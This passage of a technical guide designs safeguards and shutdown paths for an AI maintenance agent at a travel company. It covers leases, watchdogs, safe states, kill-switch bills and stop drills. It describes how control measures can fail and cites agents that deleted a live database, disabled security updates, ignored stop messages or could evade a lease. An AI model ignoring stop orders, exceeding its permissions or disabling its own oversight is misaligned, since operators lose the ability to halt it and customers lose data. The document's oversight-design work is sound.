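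If an agent repeats a command because the confirmation got lost, a *request identifier* makes the repeat harmless. The agent attaches a unique label to the command, and the receiving system records every label it has handled. If the same label arrives again, the system sends back its earlier answer without running the command again.

This protection depends on the repeated request having the same label. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that generated its own labels for payments at a simulated bank. In all 10 trials where they restored the agent to a checkpoint from before a payment, it generated a new label and the bank paid twice. In 10 trials without a restore, the bank never paid twice. The experiment used a single model, but the problem is probably common, since none of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly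 once. Wang and colleagues add that a model may word the rest of the request differently, so computing the label from the request may not produce a match either.

The harness should therefore derive the label from the job. For the nightly backup, the date is enough. A second backup command for the same night would return the first result, and the oldest backup would survive. An operator who wants a second backup that night would need a way to override this.

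A *retry limit* caps how many times an agent may repeat a failing call. If each repeat has a 50% chance of clearing a temporary fault, three repeats clear it in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of cases and six in 98.4%. Three repeats would be a reasonable limit for reading data. If a command changes something and has no request identifier, the limit should be zero, and the agent should first check whether the original command worked.

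A *circuit breaker* cuts off a failing tool for all tasks. For example, if five of the last ten calls failed, the gateway might block the tool for ten minutes, then let one call through as a test and reconnect the tool if that call works. While the tool is blocked, agents get an explicit refusal. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, explicit refusals led to far less fabrication than partial data did. But neither a retry limit nor a circuit breaker reacts to a truncated list unless the gateway checks the row count and treats a mismatch as a failure. A breaker can cut off a tool that people depend on, so if it disconnects the backup tool, it must also alert the operator.

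### Deletions and backups that people can reverse

With *delayed deletion*, the system hides the data immediately but erases it only after a fixed period. The delay has to apply to every way of deleting data, including the API, which Railway's original 48-hour window didn't cover.

A delay on deletion also has to apply at the level where the agent deletes data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had destroyed data with a command inside the database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's own API. A hosting company's delay on volume deletion therefore wouldn't help the travel company when its agent deletes individual rows. The booking table needs its own delay,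 in which the agent's credential lets it mark a row as deleted and a separate program erases marked rows after 48 hours.

Whether a 48-hour delay is long enough depends on how quickly people notice a mistaken deletion. A deletion on Friday at 6 pm becomes permanent on Sunday at 6 pm, before the office reopens. If the company mostly learns of missing reservations from customers' complaints, it needs a longer delay or an earlier alert. A longer delay takes more storage and keeps personal data for longer, including data that a customer may have asked the company to erase.

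Backups let the operator undo changes that aren't deletions, such as a wrong price written over a correct one. They should be kept in a separate account with a credential that the agent never holds, since PocketOS lost its backups along with the volume that contained them. The travel company can have a simple scheduled program copy the database into that account every night. The agent then no longer makes backups, so it can't skip one, repeat one or overwrite the oldest. The operator can also keep the agent halted over a weekend without missing a backup.

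The company also needs copies from before the error. Railway's *Backups* describes a schedule that keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. If staff notice an error after two weeks, every daily copy contains it, but at least one weekly copy is older than the error. They can load that copy into a separate database and move only the missing reservations back, which preserves the bookings made since. *Point-in-time recovery* is more precise because the system archives a log of every change, which lets an operator restore the database to any moment in the archived period, such as the second before the deletion. The operator still has to know when the damage began, and therefore needs a log that the agent can't alter.

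Railway's *Postgres backups restores* warns that restoring a volume backup removes every newer backup, so someone who picks the wrong date may lose the backup they needed. Railway reduces this risk by staging the restore for review and keeping the previous volume. Because a restore can destroy data, the agent shouldn't be able to start one alone. It also shouldn't be able to block one, for example by deleting the backups or shutting down the service that holds them. The operator needs access to the backup account that doesn't depend on the agent, and should halt the agent before using it. The drawback is that if the database fails overnight, the agent has to wake someone to restore it.

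### Why a restored checkpoint may still contain the error

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a system's state, which for an agent may include the context as well as the data. Restoring a checkpoint removes an error only if the checkpoint was saved before the error entered. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the typical fault entered 18% of the way through, and the visible failure typically came another 67% of the run later. In a run of 50 steps, that would put the fault at step 9 and the failure at about step 42. If the harness saves a checkpoint every ten steps, the ones from steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 all contain the error, so restoring the latest one, the natural first choice, would bring the error back. Only the initial state is free of it.

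Suppose the maintenance agent's harness saves a checkpoint after the query returns its 500 rows and before the deletion. The operator restores the database, then returns the agent to that checkpoint. The 500-row list is still in the agent's context, so it deletes the 1,800 reservations again. If she instead goes back to a checkpoint from before the query, the agent reruns the query and gets the same 500 rows. To recover, she has to restore the database, return the agent to a point before the query and repair the query tool.

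A checkpoint also doesn't show when the error entered. Wang and colleagues' annotating model listed checkpoints among the controls that would have both detected and reached the fault in only one of the 95 runs, compared with 41 runs for a check of the agent's beliefs against the real environment. It chose *provenance*, a record of where each stored fact came from, as the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other. These are a model's judgements, and nobody has rerun the tasks with the controls in place. But provenance would help the operator here, because it would show which query produced the list of paid reservations and when.

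Restoring the context and the data separately creates further errors. If the operator restores only the data, the agent's notes may refer to changes that no longer exist. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) calls such notes stale and separates them from general lessons that the agent can safely keep. After a restore, the note "I have moved the March bookings" is false, but "the query tool returns at most 500 rows" is still true. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and carries forward a memory of earlier attempts.

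The agent may also have changed other systems. *Planarian* (2026) takes snapshots of the agent's local files and programs, and records a compensating action for each change to a remote service, such as deleting an account that the agent created. It carries out these actions when somebody rolls the agent back. The paper reports an overhead of only 3%. However, some effects have no compensating action. A restore may also give the agent back a single-use approval that it has already used, so the system that accepts approvals has to keep its own list of used ones. When Zheng and colleagues' test server kept such a list, it rejected every reused approval.

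Servers that run language models often keep intermediate calculations to save time, and these can remain after the text they came from is discarded. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an audit in which calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although that attempt's text was no longer in the model's input. Clearing and rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

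Few researchers work on this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. Methods for undoing effects on outside systems were even rarer.

### Two rows rescored

The company can now rescore two rows of its FMEA worksheet. The illustrative scores are for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, in that order.

| Failure mode | Change | Before | After |
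|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction drops the rule to ask before restoring a backup | The gateway enforces the approval rule | 8 × 5 × 7 = 280 | 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 |
| Credential permits more than the job needs | Narrow credential and 48-hour delayed deletion | 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 | 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 |

In the compaction row, only severity changes, because a restore request now waits for the operator, whereas previously an old backup would have replaced current bookings. Compaction still drops the rule as often as before, and nobody is more likely to notice.

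In the credential row, severity falls because the new credential can't shut down the identity service. The remaining harm is a deletion that people can reverse for 48 hours. Delayed deletion alone wouldn't have justified the lower score, because it doesn't restore a service the agent has shut down. Occurrence falls because the company now sets permissions separately for each job, which makes excess permissions less likely.

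A fix can lower the severity score only if it changes the failure's effect, because severity measures what happens after the failure occurs. Suppose the company had instead repeated the approval rule in the context after every compaction. The agent might lose the rule less often, so the team could lower occurrence from 5 to 2. But if the rule did disappear, an old backup would still replace current bookings, so severity would stay at 8. The product would be 8 × 2 × 7 = 112, almost the same as the gateway's 105, although repeating the rule leaves a rare disaster and the gateway leaves a fairly frequent nuisance. If the team also lowered severity, repeating the rule would look better than the gateway.

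The military standard similarly guards against optimistic scoring by reserving its lowest probability level for hazards that are no longer present. According to a presentation from NDIA, a US defence industry association, no amount of training or warning can move a hazard to that level.

The gateway also needs its own rows, such as "the operator approves a restore without reading the request". An old backup would again replace current bookings, so the severity is 8. With an occurrence of 4 and a detection score of 7, the RPN would be 224, more than twice that of the row the gateway improved.

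### What six cyber agencies ask for

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They ask for most of the measures described here:

- Each agent has the fewest privileges its task needs, with credentials that expire when the job is done and fresh ones for high-impact actions.
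- A central policy service checks every request as it arrives, because a permission checked only at start-up can go out of date.
- Designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and the agent doesn't. The agencies' examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records.
- Agents can't change their own privileges or write to the logs, and a person reviews any request to delete a log.
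- When a situation is uncertain, the agent stops and refers it to a person.
- Operators can roll the system back to known-good behaviour.

The agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also want agents to do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out the maintenance agent, which can delete the records the travel company depends on.

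Designers must choose how long credentials last, how long to delay deletion and how many retries to allow, because the guidance sets no values for these. They must also decide which actions count as high-impact and what to do when two recommendations conflict. For example, the agencies want a failing agent to stop in uncertain situations, but also to keep working in part when some functions fail. The agencies also warn against single points of failure, yet a central service that checks every request could easily become one. Rolling an agent back to an earlier version doesn't restore the bookings it deleted, so the company still needs its own plan for recovering the data.

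### What the safeguards cost

Approvals slow the work down, and too many make the operator careless. If the maintenance agent makes 300 changes a day and she spends a minute on each, she needs five hours a day. She will probably stop reading the requests well before then, particularly if almost all of them are fine. If the gateway holds only restores and deletions of more than 50 rows, she might see four requests a day and have time to check them properly. An agent could then delete 40 wrong rows without approval, but the company can tolerate this only because delayed deletion lets somebody put them back.

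Automated checks also add expense and delay. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and can overwhelm operators if its thresholds are wrong. The delay depends heavily on the type of check. Yu and colleagues' gate takes microseconds per call, but runs took 74% longer with their version of a rival design, in which a language model reviews every call that changes something.

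Each new part can also fail. If the gateway crashes and fails open, the approval rules all stop applying, with no error message that the agent would notice. If it fails closed, the agent can't do anything, including urgent repairs. Failing closed is the better default for deletions, restores and permission changes. Read-only queries could continue if the data isn't sensitive and the database itself enforces the read-only limit.

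The company should start with changes that add little or nothing that can break. This afternoon, it can withdraw the agent's permission to shut down the identity service, and the scheduled backup is a short program that needs no language model. The gateway will take longer, and until it works, the agent shouldn't have permission to restore backups.

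## Designing a shutdown path that does not depend on the agent

Narrow credentials and reversible deletions limit the damage, but someone must still be able to stop the maintenance agent. The travel company's operator can give a stop command at the console, revoke the agent's credentials, send it a message, kill its process, or cut its access to the network or the language model. Each method depends on different things and leaves something running.

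### Six ways to stop an agent

| Way to stop | What it depends on | One fault that defeats it | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message in the context | The model reads it and complies | The model ignores it | Everything, until the model complies |
| Cancel command to the harness | The harness reads commands during a task | The harness hangs | Calls in progress, queued jobs, other agents it has started |
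| Killing the process | Access to the right machine | A supervisor program restarts the agent | Calls in progress, queued jobs, programs the agent started separately |
| Revoking credentials | Every receiving system checks for revocation | A credential nobody knew about | Calls already accepted, delegated agents with their own credentials |
| Cutting the network | Control of the network equipment | A second route out | Work on the agent's own machine, jobs that other systems have accepted |
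| Cutting access to the model | Control of the connection to the model | The harness switches to a backup model | Tool calls the harness already has, scripts, queued jobs |

The message, which Yue tried from her phone, is the only option that needs the model's cooperation. It is fine when an operator wants the agent to do something else, because the agent can tidy up first, but it shouldn't count as an emergency stop.

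Two of the faults come from features that engineers add for reliability. Many servers run a supervisor program that restarts anything that crashes, and it may restart a deliberately killed agent as if it had crashed. A harness with a second model supplier for outages may switch to it when operators deliberately cut off the first. The shutdown procedure has to turn both features off.

All six methods act on the agent or its connections, so none of them can stop a job that another system has already accepted. Some databases finish a query after the program that sent it has stopped, because they detect the lost connection only when they try to return the result. Suppose the maintenance agent has queued 400 cancellation emails and the mail system sends 20 a minute. If the operator halts the harness after five minutes, the remaining 300 emails still go out over the next 15 minutes. (All the company's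 numbers in this section are illustrative.)

The company therefore needs to cancel work at the receiving end too. The gateway can attach a job number to every call, and any queued job or sub-agent that results can carry the same number. A small program can then cancel everything with that number in the database, the mail queue and the scheduler. Sub-agents need particular care. Joint guidance by six cyber agencies, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, warns that operators can't always see when an agent starts them. It recommends expiry timers and a recorded chain of grants for delegated authority.

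The order of the steps also matters. If the operator cuts the network first, her cancel command may not reach the harness, and the monitor may stop receiving data about the agent when she needs it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave advice on stopping agents in a blog post of 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had approved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC says organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting network access and communication with the model's infrastructure. It also wants a named person responsible for each agent's operation. It advises against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent's software, and recommends separating the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the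 model where possible. An agent that gains control of its own machine then doesn't automatically gain control of the connection that operators would cut.

The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance. It had already told organisations in May to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reported. Harshil Parikh of the software company Checkmarx adds that this person must be able to do it "without a meeting", according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

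### Authority that expires by itself

Every method in the table requires someone to send an order and the order to arrive. A *lease* does not, because it is permission to act that expires after a short time unless a separate service renews it. A dead man's handle on a train works similarly, applying the brakes when the driver lets go.

At the travel company, the gateway would refuse any call from an agent without a current lease. Each lease lasts 60 seconds. The lease service renews it every 20 seconds, but only while the control channel, the link that carries the operator's commands, is working. Suppose the channel fails just after a renewal. The agent can start new calls for another 60 seconds. If it starts its longest call, which takes 20 seconds, at the last moment, its authority outlasts the channel by

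length of the lease + longest call = 60 + 20 = 80 seconds.

At 200 deletions a minute, the agent could delete about 270 reservations in 80 seconds. That time also exceeds the 60-second limit the company set in its fault tree. A 30-second lease would reduce it to 50 seconds, which is within the limit.

However, an outage of the lease service can now halt healthy agents. When the service renews a 60-second lease every 20 seconds, the agent always keeps running through an outage shorter than 20 seconds and always halts during one longer than 40 seconds. The table assumes that the service renews each lease after a third of its duration.

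| Lease | Longest call | Longest authority after the channel is lost | Outage beyond which a healthy agent always halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 50 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 20 seconds | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 40 seconds |

One ten-minute call undoes most of the benefit of a short lease, so the company has to split long jobs into short calls. The gateway could also refuse to start any call that might outlast the lease, which would reduce the 80 seconds to 60, provided that something cuts each call off at its time limit. If the gateway's clock runs five seconds behind the lease service's, the agent gets five more seconds.

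If the lease service had two outages a month of more than 40 seconds, it would halt a healthy agent 24 times a year. If the operator needs to stop the agent twice a year, there would be 12 needless halts for each necessary one. The company can accept that only if halting does little harm. The company could run a second lease service and let either one renew the agent's lease, but a stop order would then have to reach both. If the maintenance agent is responsible for repairing the lease service, it can't do so without a lease. A person needs a way to restart the service without relying on the agent or a lease.

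### Watchdogs and the control channel

A lease doesn't stop an agent that is doing harm while every connection works, but a watchdog can. The company's watchdog halts any task that lasts more than an hour, which is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine minutes. Many watchdogs instead monitor a regular signal, or *heartbeat*, from the program they guard and act when the signal stops. But a heartbeat shows only that the harness is running, and an agent that is deleting paid reservations can still send one on time.

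The watchdog should measure the agent's effects. For example, it could count the paid reservations in the database every few seconds and halt the agent if more than 20 disappear within a minute. At 200 deletions a minute, the agent would pass that limit in six seconds.

A designer who adds a second watchdog must decide whether either one can halt the agent alone. Suppose each watchdog misses 10% of harmful tasks and wrongly halts 1% of healthy ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

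| Rule | Harmful tasks missed | Healthy tasks halted |
|---|---|---|
| One watchdog | 10% | 1% |
| Two, either can halt | 1% | About 2% |
| Two, both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |

It is usually better to let either of two watchdogs halt the agent than to require both to agree, because missing a harmful deletion does more damage than interrupting a legitimate one. Watchdogs that read the same database would share some mistakes, so adding a second would help less than if their mistakes were independent.

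One fault in the company's FMEA worksheet is a watchdog that fails silently. The lease can expose this fault if the lease service renews it only after a recent signal from the watchdog. If the watchdog fails, the agent then halts within 80 seconds instead of running unguarded for months. The watchdog should run on its own machine with its own credentials, and the agent should have no permission to restart or change it.

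The control channel needs the same separation, because both stop routes still share the company's remote-access link. A mobile connection to a small device that can switch off the agent's server would be an *out-of-band* channel, meaning one that doesn't use the network it controls. Someone would still have to check what the mobile connection relies on.

### Facebook's outage and Cloudflare's kill switch

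Facebook lost its out-of-band channel in the same outage as its main network. According to the company's post-mortem, engineers doing routine maintenance on 4 October 2021 issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

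The failure then spread because of a safety rule in Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses. Under the rule, a server stopped announcing its location to the internet whenever it couldn't reach the data centres. This makes sense when one server has a bad connection, but this time all the servers lost contact at once and stopped announcing their locations, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

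Facebook's engineers had much the same problem. Both their normal and out-of-band network access were down, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours.

The DNS servers' rule resembles a lease, because both withdraw a service when contact is lost. If all the travel company's agents lose their leases together, the lease service is probably at fault. It is still safer to let the agents halt and alert a person than to extend every lease automatically, because automatic extension would let an agent keep running by shutting down the lease service.

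A kill switch triggered Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025. Cloudflare passes web traffic to its customers' sites and filters out attacks. According to its post-mortem, engineers were changing the filter to protect customers against a newly discovered vulnerability, and used the kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool that couldn't handle the change. The switch was designed to disable a misbehaving rule quickly. Engineers had used it before, but never on this type of rule, which runs another set of rules.

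The software correctly skipped the rule. Because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, later code still looked for the rule's results and hit an error when it found none. The configuration system had sent the change across the network within seconds, with no gradual rollout. For about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change, the error affected websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

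Stop code is especially likely to contain such dormant faults because it seldom runs. The faults are also more dangerous there, because a fast stop leaves no time to notice that it is doing harm. Cloudflare's engineers could at least undo their stop. A company that builds a stop should build a way to release it at the same time, and the release should not depend on anything the stop disables.

### The safe state

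A *safe state* is one in which the system can remain without intervention while people decide what to do next. A lift is in a safe state when it is stationary with its brakes on, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state with its engines off. An agent's safe state depends on its job.

| What the agent is doing | Safe state | What makes it reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Stopped at once | Nothing extra |
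| Deleting rows | Stopped at once, with the rows recoverable | Delayed deletion |
| Moving bookings | Every booking in at least one table | Copying before deleting, or a transaction |
| Repairing a service it has shut down | Service running again, or off with a person alerted | A restart timer or an alarm |
| Emailing customers | Nothing left in the queue, and a record of what went out | A command that clears the queue |

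Immediately halting a *data migration*, such as moving bookings from one table to another, can do more harm than letting it finish a step. Suppose the agent moves bookings in batches of 100, and each batch takes five seconds. Halting it after it has deleted the old rows but before it has written the new ones loses 100 bookings. Delayed deletion keeps the rows recoverable, but somebody has to notice that they are missing and restore them.

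Now suppose she can't tell whether the agent is moving bookings or deleting the wrong ones at 200 a minute. If she lets it run for another five seconds, she loses about 17 bookings if it is deleting and none if it is moving. If half of all immediate halts during a move hit the bad moment, halting a move immediately loses 50 bookings on average. She loses fewer by waiting unless she is at least 75% sure that the agent is deleting.

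No operator should have to work this out during an emergency. If the database treats each batch as a *transaction*, it makes all the changes in the batch or none of them, so a halt can't lose a booking. But a transaction that covers a whole migration may block other users and take a long time to undo, and a database transaction can't undo an email or a payment made elsewhere. The agent could instead copy each batch, check the copy and delete the originals last. A halt would then leave some bookings in both tables, but none would be lost.

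The harness or the database must decide when a step ends. If that were up to the model, almost any work could count as unfinished. A full stop for the maintenance agent might run as follows:

1. The console sends the order to the gateway and the lease service together. The gateway refuses new calls, and the lease service stops renewing.
2. The database gets five seconds to finish the current batch, then undoes whatever is incomplete.
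3. The cleanup program cancels queued jobs and sub-agents that carry the agent's job number.
4. After ten seconds, the watchdog kills the harness and tells the supervisor program not to restart it.
5. The console lists anything still running, using records from the database and the queues.

None of these steps requires a response from the model. The lease also works if the stop order reaches the lease service but not the gateway, although the shutdown then takes up to 80 seconds. The same rules must apply when a lease expires, because that can interrupt a migration just as a stop order can.

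### Agents that shut down other systems

The maintenance agent also shuts services down itself, and it can leave a service running that should stop or stop one that people need. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's example of the first error, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. The agent would do well on its stated goal while the servers became easier to attack.

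An unreliable health check can cause a needless shutdown. Suppose an agent checks a service every minute and shuts it down after one failed check. If one check in 10,000 is a false alarm, the agent would shut down a healthy service about once a week. Waiting for three failed checks in a row would take two minutes longer, during which a broken booking service might keep selling seats twice. Waiting also may not prevent a false alarm, because a bad connection between the agent and the service can make all three checks fail. A check from a different machine would be better evidence.

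The company has already taken away the agent's permission to shut down the identity service. It should do the same for everything people would use to stop the agent or recover from its actions, and for whatever those systems depend on. They now include the console, the lease service, the gateway, the watchdog and the backup account. Dependencies matter because they can be easy to miss. During the outage, Facebook's engineers discovered that many of their tools needed DNS.

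For the remaining services, the agent's shutdown commands could expire in the same way as its authority. If it shuts down the booking service for a repair, the service restarts after 15 minutes unless the agent or a person extends the shutdown. This prevents the chain of events in the STPA tables in which the operator halts the agent and nobody is left to turn the service back on. An automatic restart would be wrong if the agent had shut down the service for selling seats twice, because the double selling would resume. The company therefore has to decide in advance, for each service and each reason for a shutdown, whether the service restarts by default.

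Some shutdowns don't need a model. If the database shows two passengers in one seat, ten lines of code can suspend sales on that flight. In less clear cases, the agent can recommend a shutdown and leave the decision to the operator. The NCSC's Dave Chismon favours a similar division for automated cyber defence, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He says defenders should begin by automating the lowest-risk actions, which often means advising a person, and that more research is needed on how to prove that an action believed to be low-risk really is.

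### Kill-switch laws

The main proposal in the United States is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability.

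Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a graduated response. A developer might first have to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability, and any order would have to be proportionate to the danger. Possible triggers include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The developer would carry out the order itself, without giving the department direct access to its servers.

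The bill covers systems that earn at least $500 million a year and cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January.

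As written, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test, mostly with an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents outside red-teaming or other structured testing, and applies to systems offered to third parties. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, whereas the intrusion lasted about three days. The duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism would probably matter more than the government's power to order a shutdown, because only the developer could act in time.

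In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill on 16 September, and that Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. A single objection blocks that fast route but doesn't defeat the bill. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, would ask a federal standards institute for ways to discover and control agents.

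Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expects the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include protections focused on reporting AI incidents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. In the same article, Richard Wainwright of the identity company Okta says he hopes the bill will also consider kill switches.

The travel company is far too small for the AI Kill Switch Act to cover, but the Act might cover its model provider. If the provider had to shut down the model, the maintenance agent would lose it without warning, perhaps in the middle of a migration. Anadolu Agency says developers might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The agent would then keep running on a model that the company had never tested with its tools. The harness should therefore treat a lost or changed model as a stop order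 and go to the safe state. Contracts can help the company get notice, and TechTarget reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for terms that resemble a kill switch.

### One switch or many

Paul objected to the breadth of the mandate. He warned that it could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. A hospital that relies on such a program may be worse off without it, at least until staff can switch to another method.

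There are also engineering reasons to doubt a single universal switch. It can't take each system to its own safe state, because an agent that is reading data can stop at once while one that is moving bookings needs five seconds. It would be a common cause of failure for systems that otherwise fail separately, so a single mistaken order, bug or attacker could stop them all. Cloudflare's outage shows the damage a bug can do when a configuration change reaches a whole network within seconds. A switch that acts only on the model also does not stop queued jobs or running scripts.

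Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act can reply that its graduated measures, which each developer carries out, are much closer to a set of separate stops than to a single button. Kennedy's bill also leaves control of the switch with the companies. Proportionate orders should reserve a full shutdown for cases where continuing would do more harm than stopping.

Many separate stops can fail too, because someone has to remember all of them in an emergency. OpenAI's staff at first missed one version of the model family behind the intrusion. A single order that starts every local stop seems a better design, and it would have helped the staff if it had come with a complete list of what to stop. The operator gives the order, each system stops in its own way and reports back, and the console shows which systems haven't reported. Keeping the list complete is the hard part, since it has to include every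 copy, sub-agent and queued job, and it goes out of date whenever someone starts a new one.

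## Testing the shutdown path and keeping the analysis valid

The travel company's stop order is now designed to cover every copy, sub-agent and queued job that anyone has thought of, but the design hasn't been tested. Many of the figures behind it, such as one failed stop in 100 for each route, are assumptions. To find out whether the design works, the company has to break parts of the system on purpose and then try to stop the agent.

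### Injecting a fault and ordering a stop

The test needs a copy of the system with invented customers and a mail server that records messages without sending them. The tester should first confirm that no credential in the copy works on the live system, because PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the live database.

The team begins with the faults that could cost people their authority over shutdown, then works down the rest of the FMEA ranking. For each fault, the tester does the following:

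1. Save a reference copy of the data, and list every credential, running agent and queued job.
2. Give the agent a realistic task and inject the fault once the task is under way.
3. Record which parts receive the bad result, whether any of them flags it, and where it stops spreading.
4. Have the operator order a stop from her usual console while the fault is still active.
5. Wait until every lease, token and queue delay should have run out, then take the measurements.
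6. Restore the data and compare it with the reference copy.

Stopping a healthy system is weak evidence that the stop will work during a fault, because the fault that makes a stop necessary may also disable it. Most faults need two test runs. In one, the tester leaves all the safeguards on to learn how far the fault spreads. The gateway may then block a bad deletion before it starts, leaving nothing to stop, so in the other run the tester switches off the safeguards that would act before the stop.

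| Fault | How to cause it in the copy | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command waits behind a running task | Order the stop during a long deletion | Database undoes the unfinished batch after five seconds |
| Identity service is down | Disconnect it | Console stop works, revocation doesn't |
| Watchdog dies silently | Kill it without telling the operator | Lease expires and the agent halts within 80 seconds |
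| Gateway doesn't receive the stop order | Block its link to the console | Lease expires and the agent halts within 80 seconds |
| Agent holds an unlisted credential | Leave a spare database login on its machine | Database log shows a login that isn't on the list |

(The company's numbers in this section are illustrative.) The 80-second figure is based on the 60-second lease, so the company needs the 30-second lease to meet its own limit.

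### Four measurements

*Time to halt* is the time from the shutdown order to the last change in any system the agent can affect. The console's status light may change well before then.

*Actions after the order* include queued jobs as well as the agent's own commands.

*Access still valid* means any credential that still works. The tester uses the agent's own machine to try every credential that the agent or its sub-agents held. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, points out that killing a process is not enough if its tokens stay valid.

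*Completeness of recovery* is the share of the damage that people can undo. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction that an agent has already sent. After stopping the agent, the business still has to find out whether the payment is pending, has gone through or can be cancelled.

Suppose the tester caps the query tool at 500 rows, lets the agent delete paid reservations for three minutes at 200 a minute, and has the operator order a stop.

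| Measurement | Limit | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | 60 seconds | 6 seconds | Database log |
| Actions after the order | 200 deletions, no emails | 20 deletions, no emails | Database and mail server logs |
| Access still valid | None | One sub-agent's token | Attempted logins |
| Completeness of recovery | All 620 reservations | 618 | Comparison with the reference copy |

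A company that measured only the time to halt would have passed this test. The sub-agent did not use its token this time, but it could have. The system had already resold the seats from the two missing reservations to other simulated customers, so restoring the rows would have double-booked those seats. A backup cannot resolve that conflict, so the company needs a rule for who gets the seat.

After several drills, the company should report the slowest stop and how many stops missed the time limit. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence, warns that an average can hide occasional stops that come too late. If 19 stops take 5 seconds and one takes 2 minutes, the average is about 11 seconds, but the agent deletes 400 reservations during the slow one.

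Published stopping times need the same scrutiny. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to the software that runs the models, which checks with Control Room whether each job may continue and stores the answers for a short time. The maintenance agent's one-hour token caused a similar delay. If Control Room goes down, all requests for model output fail, so an outage can't keep a job running.

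CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds exclude detection and decision, that the research process may keep running without the model, and that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results. A script that an agent has already started could therefore still be running after the 35 seconds. The figure is useful for judging how soon the model stops producing output, but a reviewer would also want to know when the agent's last effect ended.

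### Stop drills for organisations that buy agents

A buyer seldom controls the model or the harness, so it has more reason to test the stop before it relies on the agent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill". The organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and has ceased all activity. The agent gets no system access until it passes. The article is aimed especially at national security and critical infrastructure, but the travel company could use the same rule.

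Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives network operators a more detailed version. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a supplier notice and an account update that wait in queues. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then checks independently that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded each of these steps. Tsipursky says a green dashboard isn't enough evidence that the stop worked.

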